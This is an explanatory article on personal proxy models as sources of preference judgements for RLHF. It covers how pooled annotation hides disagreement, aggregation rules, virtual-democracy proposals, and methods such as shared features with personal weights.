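# Personal proxy models as a source of preference judgements for training AI systems

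## How feedback training turns many people into one annotator

A personal proxy is a model that predicts one named person's preference judgements and supplies them in that person's place. Given two answers to the same question, it outputs the one that person would probably choose. Researchers have proposed using such models to train AI systems that many people share. Every participant gets a proxy, the proxies judge what the system produces, and an openly stated procedure combines their judgements into training data. The proposal responds to the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually collect judgements from many people and train on them as if one person had given them all.

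RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. It is now one part of a longer training process. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it beside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. He writes that RLHF mostly contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A typical example is how blunt or careful an answer should be.

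### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers give it a prompt, sample several responses, and ask a person which response is better, a judgement called a comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. Each ranking yields one comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

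The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number, the score, for a response to a prompt. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

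If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is chosen is one half. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected) across the whole dataset, which makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the model. The formula uses a score for each response but doesn't include who judged them.

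In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, responds to new prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those with high scores. OpenAI's team also subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, because heavy optimisation against a reward model ends up exploiting its errors. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but this still combines everyone's comparisons into one dataset.

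### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about a sore knee. One answer is direct and gives exercises to try, while the other is cautious and mostly about when to see a doctor. Sixty people prefer the direct answer and forty the cautious one. The formula fits these choices best when it returns the observed proportion, 0.6, which makes the gap between the two scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

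Suppose the policy gives the direct answer in a share p of cases. Its average score is the cautious answer's score plus 0.41p, which is highest when p is 1. A policy that maximises the score therefore gives everyone the direct answer, including the forty who prefer the cautious one. Any majority leads to the same policy, whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this result. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy's odds of giving the direct answer are exp(0.41/β) to 1. With a weight of 1, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split, but with a weight of 0.1 it gives the direct answer about 98% of the time.

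Mixing the answers is not obviously better, though. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give the example of users split 51 to 49. Developers can leave 49% of users unhappy all of the time or, by sampling answers in proportion to their popularity, leave all users unhappy about half of the time. With a 60 to 40 split, always giving the direct answer disappoints people in 40% of cases, and proportional sampling disappoints them in 48%. The researchers liken training that ignores who made each judgement to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average. This fictitious user is the aggregate annotator, who results when developers pool many people's comparisons without recording who made them.

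### Disagreement or doubt

The same numbers can also arise when nobody in the group has a settled view. Suppose each of the 100 people would pick the direct answer with a probability of 60% on any given day. A round of comparisons again yields about 60 votes to 40, and the fitted gap is again about 0.41. Developers can't tell the two situations apart from the pooled data, but the difference matters for what they should do. If they could choose the answer after learning who is asking, they would satisfy all 100 people instead of 60 in the first situation, but would do no better in the second.

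Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Anonymous forced choices determine a population's average leaning but, unless the choices are unanimous, leave open how much of the variation is stable disagreement. Their analysis also allows for people who have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice. Twenty people firmly in favour of the direct answer and eighty choosing at random would also produce a 60 to 40 split.

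Asking the same person twice helps distinguish a group that is split from one that is in doubt. Two people drawn at random from the group give different answers 48% of the time in either case. One person answering twice never switches if the split is stable, but switches 48% of the time if everyone is in doubt. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person switches, measures exactly the stable part of the disagreement. Identifying the people who answer at random also requires an option to abstain.

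The proof requires that a person's two answers be independent apart from their underlying leaning. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent would seem to have a firmer preference than they do. The experiments also used synthetic data built to match the theorems, so it remains unknown how much of the variation in real annotators' answers comes from disagreement between people and how much from each person's own doubt. OpenAI's InstructGPT data could not have settled this because the team, to save money, had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

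### How much annotators differ, and who they are

Annotators give different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports diverging preferences in about 39% of the 10,000 response pairs in the MultiPref dataset. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the five annotators with the most judgements in a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. These annotators disagreed on 49% of the items. Even so, the majority's choice matched each individual's between 81% and 87% of the time, so models of individuals have limited room to do better than predicting the majority's choice. Some of that room may not be real, since the dataset has no measure of how consistently each annotator would have repeated a choice.

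Disagreement between raters is harder to dismiss as noise when it varies by demographic group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then fine-tuned models on different groups' ratings, and the models behaved differently depending on whose ratings were used.

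The groups were far from uniform, however. On toxicity, agreement within each group lay between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative thus leaves a great deal unexplained, which is one reason to model persons and not only groups. (It is not a conclusive reason, because some of the variation inside a group may again be doubt.)

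Group differences do not appear in every study. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked raters from a pool of 550 to pick the preferable action in short scenarios, with ten raters judging each scenario. Their overall inclination to choose actions that express a given trait was consistent across the recorded demographic groups. This finding is compatible with the results of Ali and colleagues, because two groups can have the same average inclination across many scenarios and still differ on particular ones. The raters could also answer that neither action was preferable, but did so only 7% of the time. For scenarios of this kind, random answers from raters who have no preference but are forced to choose seem to be a minor part of the problem.

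Inconsistency may be a larger factor. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the rate of annotator inconsistency to test whether recorded preferences are valid. It finds that the rate varies between domains and affects the aggregated result, so a developer cannot assume a fixed level of noise and subtract it.

Feedback training also depends on who gets to annotate. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a stakeholder population, the people whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences should ideally count in its training. InstructGPT's annotators were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI picked them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The company conceded in 2022 that the group was "clearly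 not representative" of the people who would use the model. Outsiders know little about the pools that companies use today, and the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still lists annotator demographics among the field's open questions.

Collecting more judgements from the same few people would not fix this. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the error measured in training and the error across the whole population. The bound approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but it levels off above zero if only the number of judgements per rater grows.

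Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, describe rater pools in general as convenience samples that over-represent some groups. They mostly assert this rather than measure it, but their attempt to correct for it gives an idea of how unrepresentative a pool can be. They used PRISM, a public dataset of preferences from 1,500 participants in 75 countries (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). The largest panel they could draw from it that matched US adults on seven attributes, within a 10% tolerance, had 145 members, partly because PRISM is international. Models they trained only on this panel's judgements came closer to a set of principles from a representative US panel than models trained on the full pool.

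### What a personal proxy adds

Better recruitment does not change the 0.41. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the same proportions as the population. The 100 people with opinions about sore knees could be both diverse and representative, and pooling their judgements would still hide their disagreement.

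Personal proxies remedy that loss. Developers label each comparison with the name or pseudonym of the person who made it, then fit a separate model to each person's choices. If 60 people firmly prefer the direct answer and 40 the cautious one, their proxies should predict those preferences with near certainty. If all 100 people are unsure, each proxy should assign a probability of about 60% to preferring the direct answer. This requires enough comparisons from each person to fit their proxy accurately. Developers use proxies instead of asking people directly because the policy produces new responses throughout training, far more than anyone would agree to read.

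A developer could use such a model in three ways. The first is to tailor an assistant to a single user, which is the aim of most work on personalised reward models, including that of Barreto and colleagues. The second is to let the proxy act for a person, for example by negotiating or voting. The third is to have many proxies supply the judgements that train one shared model.

Tailoring avoids the conflict in the example, since the sixty get direct answers and the forty get cautious ones. If everyone shares one model, the conflict remains, and somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's ratings, rankings or votes into one collective result. Pooled training already contains such a rule, but nobody stated it, and Conitzer and colleagues call it "rather intransparent or flawed". Proxies do not make choosing a rule any easier. Under majority voting the forty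 would still lose, but they could read the rule and contest it.

Proxies also need to be more accurate when their judgements train a shared model. A person will notice when their own assistant misjudges their taste and can correct it, but they may never see the thousands of judgements that a proxy submits in their name for training. If many proxies share an error, the shared model will repeat it to all its users.

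## The proposals, from virtual democracy to personal models as annotators

The idea of treating models of people as voters predates ChatGPT. An early and very large version concerned a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which can only choose whom to hit. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) wanted the car to make the choice society would make. Society cannot vote in the seconds before a crash, so they built a system that approximates a suggestion from a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Researchers now call this approach virtual democracy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) defines it as learning models of individual users' preferences and using the models' predictions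 as inputs to a voting rule.

The proposals that followed differ in who holds the models, what the models learn from and how their predictions are used. Only some use those predictions to train a shared model.

### Voting on whom a car should hit

The data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session and asks which of two outcomes they prefer in each. About 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million comparisons. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

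For each person i they estimated a list of 23 weights, β_i. Multiplying each number in an outcome x by its weight and adding up the results gives that person's score for the outcome, written β_i·x. The probability that person i prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β_i·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The formula is a close relative of Bradley-Terry, but every person has their own weights. Each list is therefore a personal proxy.

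Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights in advance because they considered it too slow, in an emergency, to compute all 1.3 million predictions for a new dilemma and count them as votes. The car would carry only the average, β̄, and pick the outcome with the highest β̄·x. They prove that, once the average has replaced the individual models, this outcome is a winner under a broad class of voting rules, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. An engineer no longer has to choose among these rules, but only because the averaging has already settled every disagreement between people.

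### Averaging people or counting their votes

Averaging people's weights can produce a different result from a vote. Suppose the system describes the two answers about the sore knee by one feature, directness, which is 1 for the direct answer and 0 for the cautious one. Sixty people have a weight of 0.5 on directness and forty have a weight of −2. If the system counts one vote per person for the answer their model scores higher, the direct answer wins by 60 to 40. But the average weight is (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 2)/100 = −0.5, so a system that uses the average gives everyone the cautious answer.

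The size of a weight in this model reflects how consistently a person chooses. Someone with a weight of 0.5 picks the direct answer 69% of the time, while someone with a weight of −2 picks the cautious one 98% of the time. Averaging the weights therefore gives more influence to people who choose more consistently. This is defensible if consistency shows how much they care, but a person who applies the same crude rule to every question also chooses consistently.

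A system could also draw each person's vote at random from the probabilities in their model. In the knee example, the direct answer would then get about 42 votes in 100 and lose. Noothigattu and colleagues used such random draws as their benchmark. Across 3,000 test cases built from Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count of the drawn votes 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. The averaging shortcut therefore loses little against that benchmark, but the benchmark also favours steady choosers, and a count of each person's most likely choice might agree with the average less often. The researchers also could not check either method against the real collective choice of the 1.3 million people, because it is unknown.

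High overall agreement can hide who loses when people disagree. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed the effect of averaging weights across two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights. They treated each list of weights as an arrow of length one. The probability that two arrows rank a random pair of outcomes differently equals the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies closer to the larger group's, so the minority wins less than its share of disputed cases, and that fraction falls as the groups move further apart. In this model, a 40% minority wins about 37% of disputes when the groups disagree on half of all cases, but only about 26% when they disagree on five in six.

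Polling the models under majority rule would be harsher still, since the minority would lose every dispute. The result is a warning about averaging, but it doesn't favour a plain vote. Feffer and colleagues also let the groups misreport their weights. Whenever both groups then settle on fixed reports that neither wants to change, the majority again wins every dispute. (This part is further from practice, because the analysis has each group report its weights directly and act as a single player, whereas visitors to Moral Machine answered separate dilemmas.)

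A more basic weakness of the individual models was that people had answered only about 14 comparisons each on average, fewer than the 23 weights to be estimated. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that this may be too few for accurate models. In their simulation with 20 artificial voters and ten features, a vote based on learned models produced the same winner as a vote based on the true preferences in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100.

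*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* avoids the problem by fitting one model per country and treating the countries as voters. This keeps a real vote among models, but no model represents an individual. The food-rescue system WeBuildAI kept individual models and collected many more comparisons from a few dozen people.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Kidney exchange lets patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public preferences to decide between patients, and *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* cites their work as virtual democracy. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the method, 289 workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk gave their preferences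 over eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers derived a single set of weights for society from these preferences. The weights break ties between plans that match the maximum number of patients. The label "virtual democracy" therefore fits poorly, because the method doesn't give each person their own model or hold a vote.

This applies the aggregate annotator to patients. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights reflect how often people prefer one patient to another and cannot measure how much good a transplant does. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the weights are nine to one, but it doesn't follow that society gains nine times as much from treating the young patient.

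### Ratings from simulated evaluators

Conitzer and colleagues carried the idea over to language models in 2024. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, and the design consists of a few formulas and diagrams. It starts from the practical difficulty that people can express feedback in many forms. One evaluator ranks the responses, another rates a response "between 7 and 9", and a third writes a paragraph of complaints. To put all this into one format, developers would train an evaluation interpretation model, φ, which computes

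r = φ(x, Y, f_i, e, y).

Here x is the prompt, Y the set of candidate responses, f_i a list of features that describe evaluator i, e the evaluator's feedback in words, and y the response to be rated. The output r is a number. If the evaluator writes that they wanted the direct knee answer but that it should mention swelling, φ might return 8 for that answer and 5 for the cautious one.

Because φ needs a comment to interpret, the developers would then train a second model, the individual preference model ψ, on the ratings from φ. It receives the same information except for the comment and learns to predict the same rating:

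r_i = ψ(x, f_i, y).

After that, ψ can rate responses that nobody has read, provided that the prompts, responses and evaluators resemble those in its training data.

For the last step, the developers draw a large sample of feature lists, f_1 to f_N, that is representative of the stakeholder population. They compute a rating for each member of the sample and combine the ratings:

ρ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f_1, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)).

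The function W is the aggregation rule, and the social rating ρ replaces the ordinary reward model's score in reinforcement learning. Conitzer and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. They use the same name for a simpler version without proxies, in which a jury of real people ranks the responses to each prompt and a stated rule merges their rankings before the reward model is trained on them.

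Standard RLHF is the special case in which developers leave out the features f_i, so ψ makes the same predictions for every evaluator and becomes an ordinary reward model. Keeping the features lets developers correct for an unrepresentative pool of evaluators afterwards. For example, a company whose annotators are mostly young could still draw a sample with the right share of older people, although ψ would probably predict older people's judgements less well because it would have been trained on few of them.

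Conitzer and colleagues leave W open, but the choice can change which answer a policy learns to give. Suppose sixty simulated people rate the direct knee answer 7 and the cautious one 6, while forty rate them 2 and 8. The average is 5.0 for the direct answer and 6.8 for the cautious one, so a policy trained on averages learns to be cautious. The median is 7 for the direct answer and 6 for the cautious one, so a policy trained on medians learns to be direct. Averaging also assumes that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another.

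### Voting instead of rating

The same individual preference model could supply votes. In the variant that Conitzer and colleagues call supervised learning from simulated collective decisions, ψ again rates every candidate response for every member of the sample. A voting rule C then picks one winning response, y*, and the developers fine-tune the language model on the prompt and y*. This removes the reinforcement learning step. Under plurality voting, the direct knee answer would win by 60 to 40 and become the training example. A rule that selects several winners could pick both answers, and the developers could merge them into a list of typical answers, which would include the one the forty prefer.

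The more radical variant drops the fine-tuning. Each time a user sends a prompt, the system generates many candidate responses and many feature lists, runs the simulated vote and returns the winner. The rule and the sample can change without retraining, and the sample can even depend on the question, since different people have a stake in different questions. This takes a lot of computation. With 16 candidates and 500 simulated people, a single answer requires 8,000 ratings. The variant also produces no training data, so its proxies choose a shared system's responses without serving as annotators.

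In all these versions, everyone shares one network ψ, so only f_i can distinguish one person from another. Conitzer and colleagues say little about what the features are. If they are age, country and political leaning, two people who match on all three get identical predicted ratings, and ψ predicts the judgements of a type of person rather than an individual. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups, which suggests that such predictions would miss a lot. If f_i is instead a user vector, a short list of numbers learned from one person's judgements, the same formula yields a personal proxy.

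It is also unclear whether the sample describes real people. Conitzer and colleagues write of generating the feature lists, and a generated list can match the population's statistics without describing any living person. In that case, nobody could object that a simulated rating misrepresents them.

### Simulated citizens

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (March 2023), Jan Leike suggested describing a person in one or two pages of text, which can contain far more than a few features. Leike worked on AI alignment at OpenAI at the time but presented the idea as his own, not the company's. He based it on the mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who study a policy question, discuss it and reach a decision. He estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of the millions of value-laden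 questions that chatbots face, such as whether to refuse a racist joke or what to say about abortion.

The plan has four steps:

1. Developers collect value-laden questions, including disputed topics and grey areas in a company's content rules. They leave out mathematics and plain questions of fact.
2. They hire people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions with one another, with AI assistants to look up information, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a text about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
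3. They fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that participant's background text.
4. For a new question, they run several copies of the model with different background texts, have them debate it, and combine the results into an answer.

Leike prefers background texts to demographic data because people in the same demographic group often hold different views. His simulated citizens are therefore closer to individuals than a ψ that receives only demographic features. For the final step, he considers debate until the participants reach a compromise, an ordinary vote, and quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on questions they care about at a steeply rising cost. An ordinary vote tends to override a minority with strong views. Quadratic voting protects such a minority better but invites people to trade votes. Developers could rule out this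 trading in a simulation.

Most of this proposal is a way of answering questions, and it would contribute to the training of a shared model only through disputed responses. Leike imagines a button next to each ChatGPT response that starts a simulated mini-public on whether the response was appropriate. The user can read the whole debate or join in. If the mini-public decides against the response, the case can go to a human reviewer and then into the training data. A user who wants privacy can have the result discarded.

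He proposes three ways to measure how good the imitation is. The usual training loss is the least informative, because it mostly reflects word choice. Participants could also rate how well the model represents their values and reasoning. Holding a real mini-public on the same question and comparing the decisions would be the best test, but also the most expensive. Leike adds that developers would have to keep checking simulated debates against real people, which works only if the background texts belong to people who can take part.

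This is in tension with his claim elsewhere that the process has the advantage of being able to include the views of subgroups with no living members. Nobody from those subgroups could check whether the simulation had got their views right.

Leike acknowledges other weaknesses. The people who record the original discussions influence the results far more than anyone else, and most of the public never takes part. Language models carry stereotypes from their earlier training. When a decision goes wrong, there is no person to hold responsible. Whether the process serves the public also depends heavily on who builds it. As a partial remedy, he proposes making the process open, so that anyone could write their own background text, rerun a debate with a simulated version of themselves in it, and see whether the outcome changes.

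### Models of a single user

A 2026 proposal for "guardian angels" would give each user a digital twin, a language model adapted with data about that person to answer as they would, emulating their personality, values and preferences. The twin would keep learning from the user's logged work and ask for corrections and preferences when it needs them. The user would decide what is worth doing, while copies of the twin would carry out the work and screen incoming messages for fraud and propaganda.

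The guardian angel is the most personal of the designs and the furthest from annotation. It works for one user, and its judgements are not combined with those of other people's twins. Its methods could help to build a proxy annotator, since asking a person for well-chosen corrections is useful whatever the model is for. But the proposal does not supply feedback for a shared model. Augmented democracy and the AI stewards proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pool the judgements of personal models, but they use them to make collective decisions, not to train AI systems.

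None of these proposals both gives each participant their own proxy and uses an open rule to turn the proxies' judgements into training data. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each person but used the models to choose outcomes for a car. Conitzer and colleagues designed a way to train a language model on simulated ratings but left open whether the ratings represent real individuals. The two approaches can be combined if each f_i is a user vector for an actual participant. Developers could then no longer generate as many simulated evaluators as they like, because they would have to recruit a representative group of people and collect enough judgements from each to learn that person's vector.

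| Design | Who holds the models | What the models learn from | What they output | Where the outputs are combined | Does this train a shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues: self-driving cars | Developer; the car carries only the average | About 14 comparisons per person | A score for each outcome | In the averaged weights, before any dilemma arises | No |
| Freedman and colleagues: kidney exchange | Nobody; there are no individual models | Preferences of 289 workers, pooled | One weight per patient type | When the weights are fitted | No |
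| Conitzer and colleagues: aggregated ratings | Developer | Ratings that φ derives from people's feedback | A rating for each response and simulated person | In W, during training | Yes, as the reward |
| Conitzer and colleagues: supervised learning on the winner | Developer | The same | The same | In a simulated vote, before fine-tuning | Yes, as example answers |
| Conitzer and colleagues: vote at inference time | Developer | The same | The same | In a simulated vote for every prompt | No |
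| Leike: simulated mini-publics | Whoever runs the simulation | Recorded discussions and background texts | Arguments and votes | In a debate or vote on each question | Only contested answers, after human review |
| Guardian angels | The user, or a provider acting for them | The user's logged work and corrections | Completed tasks and screened messages | Nowhere | No |

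## How a personal proxy is built

A real participant provides little data for learning a user vector. An ordinary reward model needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). One person supplies a few dozen at most, since each comparison requires reading two responses. PRISM's participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

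Most methods therefore use many people's comparisons to train a large shared part of the model, and each person's own comparisons to determine only a small part. The methods differ mainly in this small part, which can be a handful of numbers or a paragraph of text.

### One model per person, or one for everyone

Suppose people in general pick the direct kind of answer 60% of the time, while one participant, over many such questions, would pick it 70% of the time. A pooled model predicts 60% for her however much data it has, so it is always off by 10 points. Statisticians call this error bias. A model fitted only to her own answers does not have this bias, but its prediction depends on which answers she happened to give, and the resulting error is called variance. Its typical error is about 14 points after 10 answers, 10 after 21, and about 5 after 100. The pooled model has a smaller typical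 error for her until she has given 21 answers.

For someone who picks the direct answer 90% of the time, the pooled model is off by 30 percentage points, and a personal model based on just one of their answers is already as accurate. People whose tastes are far from the average, whom pooled training serves worst, therefore gain from a personal model soonest.

These numbers are for one kind of question, but a reward model has to cover every kind of prompt, which moves the break-even point far beyond what one person can supply. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, training a separate model for each person took about 25 times as much data per person as sharing most of the model. But Barreto and colleagues show that if everybody agrees, a model that can tell people apart may need more data to reach the same error than one that can't.

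*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways to balance bias against variance. Developers can learn one representation of the responses that everyone shares, and a short list of numbers for each person. If people have given too few answers for this, developers can group them into clusters with similar preferences and train one model per cluster. A cluster model describes a type of person, defined by people's choices rather than their demographics.

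### Shared features and personal weights

In the simplest design, the shared part describes each response by a few numbers, called features, and the personal part is one weight per feature. The score that person u gives to response y for prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is the list of features and w_u the person's list of weights. The formula resembles the one for the self-driving car, but nobody writes down the features in advance. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which would output a single score, with one that outputs several numbers. From comparisons labelled with the raters' pseudonyms, they then fit the features and everybody's weights together under the Bradley-Terry formula.

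Suppose that training has produced two features, brevity and caution. For the question about the sore knee, answer A is a short list of exercises and has the features (0.8, 0.2). Answer B is a longer text about when to see a doctor and has the features (0.3, 0.9). A participant's weights are (1.0, −0.5), so she likes short answers and mildly dislikes cautious ones. The scores are

A: 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70

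B: 1.0 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.15.

The gap is 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.70 that she prefers A.

She then picks B. To learn from this, the developer moves the weights in the direction that makes her choice more probable, which is called a gradient step. With a step of size 1, the new weights are the old ones minus 0.70 times the difference between the two answers' features:

(1.0, −0.5) − 0.70 × (0.5, −0.7) ≈ (0.65, −0.01).

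The gap shrinks to 0.33, and the probability for A falls to 0.58.

She may have preferred B because she cares less about brevity than the proxy's weights implied, or because she does not mind caution after all, and her choice alone does not show which. The gradient step divides the correction according to how much the answers differ on each feature. They differ more in caution, so that weight changes more, and this one choice removes nearly all of her estimated dislike of cautious answers. Only further comparisons can show whether that change was right.

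A developer fits the weights to all of a person's comparisons at once. With the features fixed, this is logistic regression, which has no suboptimal local optima. The fit still requires a penalty on large weights. For example, if a participant has answered three questions and chosen the shorter response each time, an infinite weight on brevity fits her choices best.

Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed versions of this design at about the same time. *LoRe* requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. The weight of −0.5 in the example would break that rule, so the model can express a dislike of caution only if one of the shared features rewards bluntness. The rule's advantage is that nobody's score gap between two responses can exceed the largest gap on any single feature, which limits how much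 larger one person's score gaps can be than another's.

Shenfeld and colleagues allow any weights but found training unstable. The model multiplies features by weights, so doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction, and there is no way to tell from the data which version is right. To stabilise training, they penalised large weights and started from the main patterns in a table of each person's choices. Such a table requires several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants mostly judged different ones, so the researchers used a language model to supply the missing judgements. The shared part of their PRISM proxies therefore depends heavily on simulated judgements.

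Real features also have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each feature and asked it to label the feature. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the attributes they had used to generate the data. These labels are another model's guesses, so a participant who wants to check her weights would also need to see the example responses.

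More features can describe people more finely but take more comparisons to fit. With 40 comparisons per person, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six features. Barreto and colleagues point out that with too many features, the design goes back to being a separate model for each rater.

Barreto and colleagues tested a method that skips the pseudonyms. They trained an ordinary reward model on pooled data, then fitted personal weights to its internal features. With simulated raters, this did no better than the pooled model itself, apparently because features learned without information about who made each choice do not capture what people disagree about.

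### Vectors inside the language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, put the personal part at the model's input instead. Each user has a vector that the system inserts before the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. In one version, this vector is the sum of a shared vector and a personal offset. In another, it is a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 cluster vectors.

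There is no separate reward model. Li and colleagues use direct preference optimisation to train the vectors and the language model together. Each comparison counts twice, once with the person's own vector and once with the generic one, so that the generic vector learns what people have in common. The result is a model that writes responses for a particular person, but it can also judge responses written by other models. Its score for a response is

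β ln[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the trained model's probability of producing the response for person u, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β is a constant set by the developer. Suppose β is 0.1, and answer A is 20 times as probable under the trained model as under the starting model, while B is equally probable under both. A then scores 0.3 higher, and the proxy gives it a probability of 57%.

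One of their tests shows what can go wrong when such a model generalises from comparisons. Li and colleagues replaced the choices of ten real annotators of Reddit summaries with simple rules, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the trained model produced empty responses, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because someone who always prefers the shorter text would like an empty one best. But no real person who picks the shorter of two summaries wants an empty one. A proxy that judges a policy's new responses can make the same error, since training will push the policy towards whatever the proxies score highly, including texts unlike any the participants compared.

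### A vector inferred from a few comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), uses a second network, the encoder, instead of fitting personal weights. The encoder takes a person's comparisons and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in a vector z, which together describe a range of plausible vectors. The reward model then takes z and a new response and computes that person's score for the response.

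During training, the developer picks a person, gives the encoder some of their comparisons, and adjusts both networks so that the resulting z predicts their other choices. A penalty keeps everyone's vectors near a common distribution, so that two or three odd answers cannot push a person's vector to an extreme. In the experiments with language models, the encoder used one to eight comparisons, but it had to distinguish only two to four artificial types of user, such as those who always prefer the more helpful response and those who always prefer the more honest one.

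Poddar and colleagues also describe a problem that affects every proxy that outputs scores. Comparisons provide information only about the gap between two scores, and training can leave different people's scores on very different scales. This doesn't matter when each proxy serves only its own user, but if one shared policy learns from many proxies, the person whose scores vary most will have the most influence. They therefore replace the raw score with the probability that the person would prefer this response to others in the dataset, which lies between 0 and 1 for everybody.

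The encoder can also fail through posterior collapse, which Lee and colleagues warn occurs when people have given few comparisons. The encoder then returns almost the same distribution for everyone, and the reward model learns to ignore that distribution. This failure is hard to notice because each participant would still have a proxy, but every proxy would give the aggregate annotator's answers.

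### Uncertain weights and unlabelled responses

Lee and colleagues combine shared features with an encoder. The encoder turns each comparison into a position in a space of preferences, with a variance that is lower when the position is more precise. It then merges a person's comparisons into one position, giving more influence to the precise ones. If one comparison places someone at 1 on some axis with a variance of 1, and another places them at 3 with a variance of 4, the merged position is 1.4 and its variance is 0.8. Each feature also has a position in that space, and it gets more weight the closer the person is to it.

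Under this formula, two comparisons that contradict each other reduce the variance just as much as two that agree. But in the case studies, a person with mixed choices had a wider distribution than a person with the same number of more uniform choices. Since the encoder processes each comparison separately, it must have assigned larger variances to some kinds of comparison than others.

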